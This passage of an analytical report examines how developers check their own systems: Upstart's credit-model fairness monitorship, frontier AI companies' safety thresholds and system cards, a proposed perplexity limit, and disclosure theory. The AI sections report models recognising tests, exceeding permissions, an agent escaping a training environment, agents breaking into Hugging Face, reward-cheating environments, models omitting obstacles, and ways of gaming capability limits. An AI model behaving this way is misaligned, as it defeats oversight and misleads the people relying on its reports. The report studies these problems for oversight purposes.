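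standard error = standard deviation / √(number of batches) = 17.7 / √5 ≈ 8

If the lender repeated the test with new batches, the current model's average would have roughly a two-in-three chance of falling within 8 points of 500. The lender was willing to use a model that might score 508, so it can hardly call the alternative's 505 unacceptable. The monitor's rule would therefore accept the alternative.

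The monitor in Upstart's case calculated a standard error of 10 points. Model 2 was 4.8 points worse, which was within that range, while Model 4 was outside it at 15.3 points.

#### Which comparison is better?

Upstart's method is better for telling whether one model is less accurate than the other. Some batches of loans are harder to predict than others, and testing both models on the same batches largely removes that source of variation. In the example, the monitor's range is wide mainly because batch 4 was hard for both models to predict.

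But a reliable difference can be too small to matter. With enough data, a lender could detect a tiny loss of accuracy and use it to reject almost any alternative. Alternatives usually do worse on the lender's chosen score, because the lender built the existing model to do well on it. The monitor warned that if a lender accepts only alternatives that match the existing model exactly, an elaborate testing programme could become "window-dressing". Upstart says its approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor has not verified this claim.

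The monitor tried to test whether the loss would matter in practice. In one experiment, it trained a simpler model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This is weak evidence, because the monitor had chosen which variables to remove using data that included the later loans. It also found that Model 2 predicted default alone about as well as Upstart's model did. The lost accuracy may therefore have had more to do with early repayment, which matters to investors but doesn't mean that anyone received a loan they couldn't afford.

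The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because its margin depends on how precisely the lender has measured the existing model. A lender with less data would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy. According to the monitor's figures, the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 5 with 15 batches, the minimum Upstart normally uses. Model 2 would then only just pass, although nothing about the model or Upstart's business would have changed. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, because the extra batches were not fully independent.

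A lender could avoid both problems by deciding in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose. Some lenders already do this, according to the monitor. For example, they might tolerate a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure before rebuilding an ageing model, and apply the same limit to a fairer alternative. They would then find it hard to argue that a 3% drop is harmless when a model gets old but unacceptable when it would help Black applicants. Upstart's own practice lends some support to its position. It typically updates its model only for an improvement of at least 1 point, which suggests that it takes a difference of 4.8 points seriously.

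None of these methods can determine how much profit investors should give up so that more Black applicants get loans. The agreement called for alternatives that would "maintain" the model's predictiveness, but it didn't specify how close to the original they had to be. The law was not much clearer. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the test was whether less disparate means could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well". The monitor knew of no court decision on a directly comparable case and accepted that a judge might side with Upstart.

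The talks ended without agreement, and Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's standard. The monitor refused to give way on this point, which is some evidence that Upstart's money had not bought its opinion.

### Models that change during the checks

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished the analysis for its September 2022 report. Model 2 was an alternative to the old model, so the monitor recommended its method for future updates rather than Model 2 itself.

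A similar problem had already ended Upstart's arrangement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In 2017, the CFPB gave Upstart a *no-action letter*, an assurance that it would not take action against the company over specified legal questions about its model. The agency renewed the letter for three years on 30 November 2020, the day before the monitoring agreement took effect, according to JD Supra's *Fintech Legal Report* (2022). As a condition, Upstart had to tell the CFPB about significant model changes before making them.

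In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to its credit model, and the agency wanted more time to review them. Upstart then asked to end its no-action letter early so that it could respond promptly to market changes (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter*, 2022). The CFPB wrote in its order, quoted by Banking Dive, that Upstart's changes were "not possible" if the agency carried out "the appropriate level of monitoring and review". It terminated the letter that June and warned that the public could misconstrue it.

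Upstart may have had good reasons to hurry, since a credit model that is slow to reflect a change in the economy can misjudge many borrowers. But a developer that controls the timing of updates can also make a review obsolete, even unintentionally. The monitor recommended that the developer test each update before release, which avoids the delay but again makes the developer responsible for checking its own model.

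### Disparate impact law in December 2026

The two groups' main leverage over Upstart was their right to sue if it refused a recommendation. A federal rule has since weakened that kind of threat. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's page on the regulation, says the changes bring lenders' obligations into line with the statute, which in its view does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

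Federal agencies had already begun to drop such cases. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce the law, and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

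Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, and so is the use of close proxies. If a monitor tested Upstart's model for proxies today, the results would still be directly relevant to the company's compliance with Regulation B. But a low approval ratio for Black applicants would not by itself mean that the regulation required Upstart to look for an alternative.

When the OCC replaced its model guidance in April, it also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. According to the monitor's 2022 report, the bulletin had warned that a scoring system might be unlawful if the lender could replace a variable with a "comparably predictive" one that produced a less discriminatory result.

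Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in May, arguing that the statute does allow disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) lists SolasAI and BLDS, which worked on the Upstart monitorship, among the plaintiffs. Both companies sell bias testing and could lose business if lenders no longer had to worry about disparate impact, though judges can assess the legal argument for themselves.

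The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it remains in force for now. The two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, predicts that the loser will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well decide that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which negotiated the Upstart agreement, is helping to represent the plaintiffs in the second case. They sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

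Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. When the CFPB issued its rule, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advised lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they could still be liable under many state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general said in September that they would continue to enforce civil-rights protections in lending and other areas.

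The mortgage industry is contesting some of the state rules. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that lenders argue the rule pushes them towards choices based on race, which federal law forbids. This is a difficult question, as the monitor's search for alternatives shows. The monitor considered race when comparing models, but none of the models used an applicant's race to make a decision.

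The answer may therefore depend on the type of loan and the borrower's state. For a personal loan unrelated to housing, a developer could find a large gap in approvals, identify a slightly less accurate model that would narrow it, and keep the existing model without breaking Regulation B. A state with its own disparate-impact law could still object, but it would first have to learn that the alternative existed.

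## How AI companies justify the safeguards on their own frontier models

The monitor of Upstart's credit model used a numerical threshold, and Upstart didn't decide whether its model had passed. Developers of frontier models mostly write their own thresholds, often in words rather than numbers, and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. They also choose the safeguards and publish a system card explaining why they think release is acceptable. Each of these decisions affects how soon the company can sell the model, and to whom.

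| Step | Who decides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Set a danger threshold | The company, in its safety policy | The wording and any announced changes |
| Choose the tests | Mostly the company | The tests it reports, but seldom any it dropped |
| Run the tests | The company, with outside testers for some | Summaries, unless the testers publish their own reports |
| Judge whether the model crossed the threshold | The company | The verdict and some reasons, but often not what result would have changed it |
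| Pick the safeguards | The company | The effect on ordinary use, but few details of how the safeguards work |
| State the remaining risk | The company | A public report, sometimes with passages removed |

### Setting the threshold

A frontier developer's safety policy usually names dangerous capabilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards. Setting this threshold early commits the company before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

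OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Outsiders can dispute this definition because OpenAI has published it, but OpenAI's staff still decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

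Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which covers help with novel weapons. Another threshold covers the automation of AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could leave people little time to check them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research since the previous report.

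A company that revises a threshold as its models approach it has the same freedom Epic had in choosing a definition of sepsis. It can have good reasons for the revision, since the people who first wrote the threshold had to guess what later models would be like. Anthropic at least announced its changes, so readers can ask whether the current model would have crossed the old threshold.

### Choosing and running the tests

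OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models released on 17 November, the more powerful Astra and the cheaper Sol. For each kind of danger, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results counted towards the rating. But OpenAI decides which tests belong in each group, and a worrying result presumably matters less in the second group.

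Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, describes an exercise in which people used the model for difficult scientific work. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and sixteen on one about rare earths. Graders scored their reports and estimated how long the work would have taken without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a blogger who reviews most major system cards, quotes the main results.

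Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours, or two eight-hour working days, without Mythos 5.2. The graders thought reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 to reproduce work done with Claude Opus 5.5, a less powerful model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

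Participants' opinions about what they could have done without a model are fairly weak evidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stronger design, in which novices try to simulate the steps of a weapons attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helped.

Outside organisations run some of the tests. The 5.2 card describes testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and a report by METR. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model before GPT-6.2, includes results from the Institute and Apollo Research. Readers usually learn these findings from the developer's own summary, which can contain mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the next day corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's findings to match the latest version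 of that group's report.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. It found mixed changes in biological capability and no distinct jump.

SecureBio also found a gap in the safeguards. OpenAI's protection against biological misuse has two layers. The model should refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called *classifiers* should block any that it doesn't refuse. With the classifiers turned off, an early version of Astra rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the gap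 would not by itself have exposed the public, but the release would have depended on one layer instead of two. Few customers could have discovered this, because they can't turn the classifiers off.

### Judging the results

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that the company doesn't make clear what result would have changed its conclusion. In his description, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up moderately, then decides by "vibes". He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but doubts it will detect when a model becomes dangerous.

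The exercise shows why the missing threshold matters. Between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, the estimated time saved nearly doubled, while the feasibility scores stayed low. A company that wanted to release the model could emphasise the low feasibility scores, a more cautious one could emphasise the time saved, and both would be reporting the results accurately. If Anthropic had written beforehand that a feasibility score of 5 would count as crossing the threshold, readers could have checked the conclusion without trusting anyone's judgement.

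A fixed number has drawbacks too, because the ability to help with a weapon depends on many skills. A model could score well on the chosen test but be useless in a laboratory, or the reverse. A company might also train its models to do badly on that test. Some judgement therefore seems unavoidable, but the person judging works for the company that wants to sell the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, acknowledged the difficulty, saying the company had judged CB-2 not met "with some uncertainty".

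Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated its threshold for automated research as crossed. A few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) reproduces a TechCrunch report that says this was the company's first model release since METR's assessment. METR's estimate let Mowshowitz challenge the company's judgement with an outside measurement, but it can't settle the disagreement alone, because the answer also depends on how Anthropic worded the threshold, which it had changed in August.

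OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It also rated Astra, but not Sol, as High for AI self-improvement. These ratings bring tighter safeguards and more scrutiny, so they are some evidence that OpenAI doesn't just choose the lowest rating it can defend. But a Critical rating doesn't prevent release. That decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which OpenAI also judges.

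### Picking the safeguards

Anthropic sells one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser protections, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both cost $8 per million input *tokens* (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens.

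Matching the level of control to the user is sensible, since a hospital laboratory may need help with a virus that Anthropic wouldn't want to give a stranger. But Anthropic decides who qualifies, and approving more organisations brings in more revenue. The company describes its verification programmes as "recently expanded". Outsiders can't tell whether the expansion reflects better vetting or looser standards without knowing how many applicants the company rejects or how often approved customers misuse the model.

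Customers can measure how much the safeguards reduce a model's performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programmer's blog, describes how users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. Within a day, an outside testing firm showed that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

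The same blog also reports, citing the 5.1 card, that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the system was on the fallback model, after the safeguards had passed it the request. The safeguards were meant to reduce one danger, but they left users relying on a model that was easier to attack.

Both admissions are damaging, specific and useful to customers, but they mostly concern the safeguards' effects on legitimate users. The benefit to the public is much harder to measure because it consists of attacks that didn't happen. Thousands of programmers would complain if Anthropic's safeguards were too strict, but if they were slightly too weak, perhaps nobody outside the company would know until someone had used the model to cause harm. Ordinary commercial pressure to loosen safeguards is therefore stronger than the pressure to tighten them.

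### Stating the remaining risk

In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning the pursuit of aims the developer didn't intend. The argument consists of numbered claims, each with its probability estimated in words, so readers can see where it is weakest.

One part concerns severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. The company considers this "very unlikely". If it did exist, the company thinks its monitoring and other protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The risk from this source is roughly:

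P(catastrophe) = P(unnoticed misalignment) × P(protections fail, if it exists)

Anthropic gives no percentages, so the figures here are invented. If "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of unnoticed misalignment and "somewhat likely" means the protections work 60% of the time, the risk is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the chance of unnoticed misalignment is really 10%, the risk rises to 4%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the model being safe to begin with, and less on anyone's ability to contain it.

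Anthropic gives four reasons to believe that its model is not misaligned. Earlier Anthropic models show no sign of such misalignment, deliberate attempts to create misaligned models have been informative, the training processes were somewhat unlikely to produce it, and an alignment assessment didn't find it. The company says each reason makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if the same mistake could undermine several of them.

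If a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, assessments of the current model and of earlier ones could be wrong. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, saying that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe". It also lists the possibilities that models have hidden abilities and that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

The report contains redactions and a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. Claude may catch errors that employees miss, but it can't provide independent assurance, because Anthropic trained it and the assessment is about whether models like it deserve trust.

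### What the admissions are worth

In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested (noted in Mowshowitz's 2026 review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This admission is credible because it goes against OpenAI's interest, and it also weakens the evidence OpenAI uses to justify the release.

A little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a safe model passes a behavioural test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes it 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9.5, and a reader who began at even odds becomes about 90% confident. Now suppose an unsafe model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Its chance of passing becomes:

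P(pass, if unsafe) = r + (1 − r) × 0.10

If r is one half, an unsafe model passes 55% of the time. A pass now multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.7, which raises the reader's estimate to 63%. These figures are invented, and a model that recognises a test might behave the same way regardless. OpenAI's finding may partly reflect a model that talks more openly about its suspicions. Even so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety the more often the model can recognise the test.

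Developers can make their tests more realistic. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating how its own staff use Codex, its programming tool. These simulations should be harder to distinguish from real work than an invented puzzle, but an outsider would need access to the simulated conversations to judge how realistic they were.

A similar problem appears in Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Models learn many skills by practising in *training environments*, artificial settings that reward success. A badly designed environment can reward cheating, so Anthropic screens its environments. The company candidly says it has not quantified how well this screening works, which leaves a gap in its argument that training probably didn't produce a misaligned model. Anthropic can still believe that the screening usually works, but without measurements that belief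 isn't strong evidence for its conclusion.

Such candour means a reader can reasonably put more trust in the test results that appear in the same document. Employees who wanted only to sell the model would have left these passages out, and a company that publishes bad news is probably hiding less of it than one whose reports contain none. The reader still need not accept the company's conclusion, because an honest admission that safeguards have not been fully checked is a good reason not to rely on them yet.

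The timing of system cards also limits what an admission can show. Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish them on the day of release, after deciding that the problems are acceptable. Readers therefore rarely see an admission that changed a decision, and they can't tell how bad a result would have to be to change one. Actions provide better evidence. In September, after an AI agent got out of a restricted training environment, OpenAI by its own account temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI is the source of that claim, but a pause is harder to fake than a written admission of limitations.

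Some of a company's admissions are useful even to a reader who distrusts its overall conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the problem. A firm that uses the models through other software can add similar instructions and have someone check that any task the model marks as finished is complete.

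### Warnings that also sell

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September model, lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, among the model's achievements. The same ability is part of why the model needed special safeguards. Anthropic's June launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise puts warnings of serious damage next to claims that the models have strong cyber capabilities. A security company might see either warning as a reason to use the models.

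A warning can be both true and good for sales, so showing that it helps the company doesn't refute it. Marketing is a less plausible motive when a company admits that its model fails to mention a missing file. It also matters whether the company gives anything up. Restricting access to Mythos loses some customers, although exclusivity may make it more attractive to those who qualify. Outside tests can help check for exaggeration in particular, as SecureBio's did when it found no jump in Astra's biological capabilities.

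Claims of good behaviour need at least as much care, since they can persuade customers to supervise less. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence" in its judgement. It based this partly on a new test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when facing a difficult task. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident METR later reviewed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases, and Astra in none.

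The fall from 48% to zero is a large improvement on that test, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and used the result in an advertisement. A developer that has just had a public failure has a strong incentive to train its next model to avoid that failure, but customers need to know about the failures nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI also admitted the 48% figure when it had a better model to sell. A customer deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised would learn more from the rate of unauthorised actions in real use.

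### How outsiders score the documents

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose third edition came out in December 2025, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building a model, the model itself and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two years aren't fully comparable, because the 2025 edition included new indicators and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

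IBM scored highest on the index with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. The leading frontier developers finished in the middle. IBM doesn't make the most capable models, so it has fewer dangerous secrets to protect. Its high score also doesn't mean that its products are safer, because the index measures whether a company has disclosed something, and a company could score well by thoroughly documenting a weak safeguard.

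The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) tries to judge the practices themselves. A panel of outside experts grades nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and the companies' answers to a survey. The grades follow the American university scale, in which an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F nothing. The reviewers include Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) web page. These are the results for the five largest Western developers of frontier models:

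| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D | F |

The last column, existential safety, grades how well a company is preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Anthropic's grades range from B+ for sharing information to D+ for existential safety, and every other company in the table also scored at least one full grade lower on existential safety than on sharing information. The experts evidently thought that a company could explain itself fairly well without showing that it could control what it was building. Readers of an impressive system card could make the same distinction.

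Google DeepMind matches OpenAI on risk assessment and information sharing. Meta and xAI give outsiders much less information, so customers have fewer admissions and claims to assess. Silence does a company little harm if buyers compare only the problems that each company reports. A customer who read Anthropic's long list of limitations and then bought a model from a company that had published none would be rewarding poor disclosure.

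Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for risk assessment fell from a B in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a C+ in the current edition. The indicators changed a little between editions, so this could partly reflect stricter marking. The Institute also reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

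The Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it has an interest in giving companies low grades. Expert panels also have to turn uncertain judgements into letters. But readers can compare the grades with the companies' own documents, and the Institute doesn't sell a competing model.

### An argument over yardsticks

If each company chooses its own threshold, a more cautious company can lose customers to a less cautious one. In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing companies' models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also published OpenAI's own measurements.

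Perplexity depends on the probability p that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, which is about 1.39 in this example. They measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards, comes afterwards.

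Pachocki suggested limits that companies would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

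Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

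A comparison of two older OpenAI models supports the first objection. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining loss would not restrict. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems, so a limit on pretraining might move the risk somewhere harder to manage.

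*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could game such a limit. The company could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear very weak. Anyone would notice that trick, but a company could find subtler ones, such as changing how it divides text into tokens. Auditors would need to read the training methods and data to catch these, and it might be unclear which changes counted as cheating.

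They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then make a sudden leap when it ended. They still favour the proposal because it would gain time and give companies a standard to improve. A measurable limit is also harder to game than the written argument for a model's safety that a system card largely offers today.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stand to gain from the choice of measure. A shared limit would spare OpenAI the disadvantage of being cautious alone, and it would most restrict the company closest to it. A company that was especially good at reinforcement learning would prefer a limit on pretraining, while one that was better at pretraining would prefer a limit on something else. Outsiders can't easily tell which company the proposal favours because perplexity is hard to compare across companies, which Pachocki himself lists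 as one of the proposal's problems.

Both companies also gave something up to take part. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. That makes the measurements more credible than a proposal without data, but it gives less support to either company's opinion about where a limit should be. Larsen and colleagues would want a reasonable third party to decide whether companies had kept to the limit, and OpenAI hasn't named one.

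## Does publishing more information correct for the interest?

The most obvious remedy for a developer's conflict of interest is to make the developer publish more information. Two results in economic theory from the early 1980s suggest that this works well if readers can check the claims and badly if they can't. Laboratory experiments and a short-lived federal rule on hospital software also provide some evidence of how real readers behave.

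### Claims that nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows something that a listener needs to know. The adviser can send any message, true or false, without penalty, and the listener then acts on it. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. The adviser always prefers an action that differs by an amount b from the one that is best for the listener.

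Suppose the oversight a product needs is a number between 0 (none) and 1 (a person checks every output), with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and the buyer doesn't. The buyer wants to apply exactly that much oversight, while the developer wants the buyer to apply 0.1 less, because a product is easier to sell if people don't have to watch it closely. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the oversight applied and the amount they want.

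The developer can't credibly report the exact number. If the buyer believed every report, a developer whose product needed 0.6 would report 0.5. A buyer who expected this would add 0.1 to each report. The developer would then report 0.4, and the buyer would have to add still more.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Imagine that the developer says only "light oversight" or "close oversight", and that the buyer takes "light" to mean any need below a dividing line t. The buyer's best response to "light" is the average of the values from 0 to t, which is t/2. The best response to "close" is the average from t to 1, which is (1 + t)/2. For the developer to respect the line, it must be indifferent between the two responses when its product needs exactly t. The level it would prefer, t − b, must therefore be halfway between them:

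t − b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ + 2b

When b is 0.1, the line between "light" and "close" falls at 0.7. The buyer sets oversight at 0.35 if the developer says "light" and at 0.85 if it says "close". A developer whose product needs 0.7 would like 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

A third message wouldn't be credible, because by the same reasoning each band of values has to be 4b (here 0.4) narrower than the band below it, and three such bands don't fit between 0 and 1. However long the developer's report is, the buyer can learn from it only which side of 0.7 the product is on. A smaller conflict allows more credible messages, three when b is 0.05 and seven when it is 0.01. When b reaches 0.25, the dividing line reaches 1, and nothing the developer says is credible.

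The buyer could also ignore the developer completely, and these are the most informative outcomes the model allows. Even so, a product that needs 0.1 and one that needs 0.65 both get 0.35. The buyer is right on average, but the second product gets about half the oversight it needs.

The developer also loses when it can't prove the true number to the buyer. Its average squared miss is about 0.041, and would fall to 0.01 with proof. A moderately biased developer therefore has its own reason to want someone to verify its claims.

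The model assumes that the buyer knows b, the size of the developer's bias, that the developer knows exactly how much oversight its product needs, that the two deal with each other only once, and that nobody punishes a false message. Real developers have reputations to protect and customers who can sue, but real buyers usually don't know how large the developer's bias is. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had people play a version of the model for money. Advisers revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts, and listeners believed more of what they heard. This extra trust helps listeners when the adviser is honest but leaves them exposed when the adviser isn't.

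### Claims that a buyer can check

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check whatever they say.

Suppose five developers sell programs that miss 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of cases. If none of them publishes its figure, buyers expect any given program to miss 30%. The two best developers gain by publishing. Buyers then expect the remaining three programs to miss 40% on average, so the developer with 30% publishes too. That raises the expected rate for the last two to 45%, and the developer with 40% publishes. Buyers can then infer that the last developer's program misses 50%, so they learn every figure without a law that requires disclosure.

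In practice, many developers stay silent and still find customers. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for many of the authorised AI devices they examined. One explanation, from Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that buyers may not know whether the seller has anything to disclose.

In an example with the same five miss rates, half of all developers never test their programs, and the untested programs miss 30% on average. After the developers that measured 10%, 20% or 30% publish their results, most of those still silent have never tested, and buyers expect a silent developer's program to miss about 34%. Developers that measured 40% or 50% are therefore better off staying silent. A law requiring every developer to run the test and report the result would stop developers from hiding high miss rates this way.

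Buyers can also underestimate how bad withheld information is. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) had some players in a laboratory game decide whether to show a number to others, who then guessed it. The first group tended to show good numbers and withhold bad ones, and the second group underestimated how bad the withheld numbers were.

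The sellers in both theories have an interest in being believed, and the results differ because buyers can check the claims in one and not in the other. Fifty more pages of assurances in a system card may therefore tell a customer very little, while a single miss rate that a hospital can measure again on its own patients may tell it a lot. (A high score on a transparency index doesn't show which kind of claim a company published.)

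### Disclosing the conflict itself

A developer could also disclose its interest, for example by telling buyers that it earns more when they supervise less. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed the value of coins in several jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from other students who had examined it closely.

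Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this.

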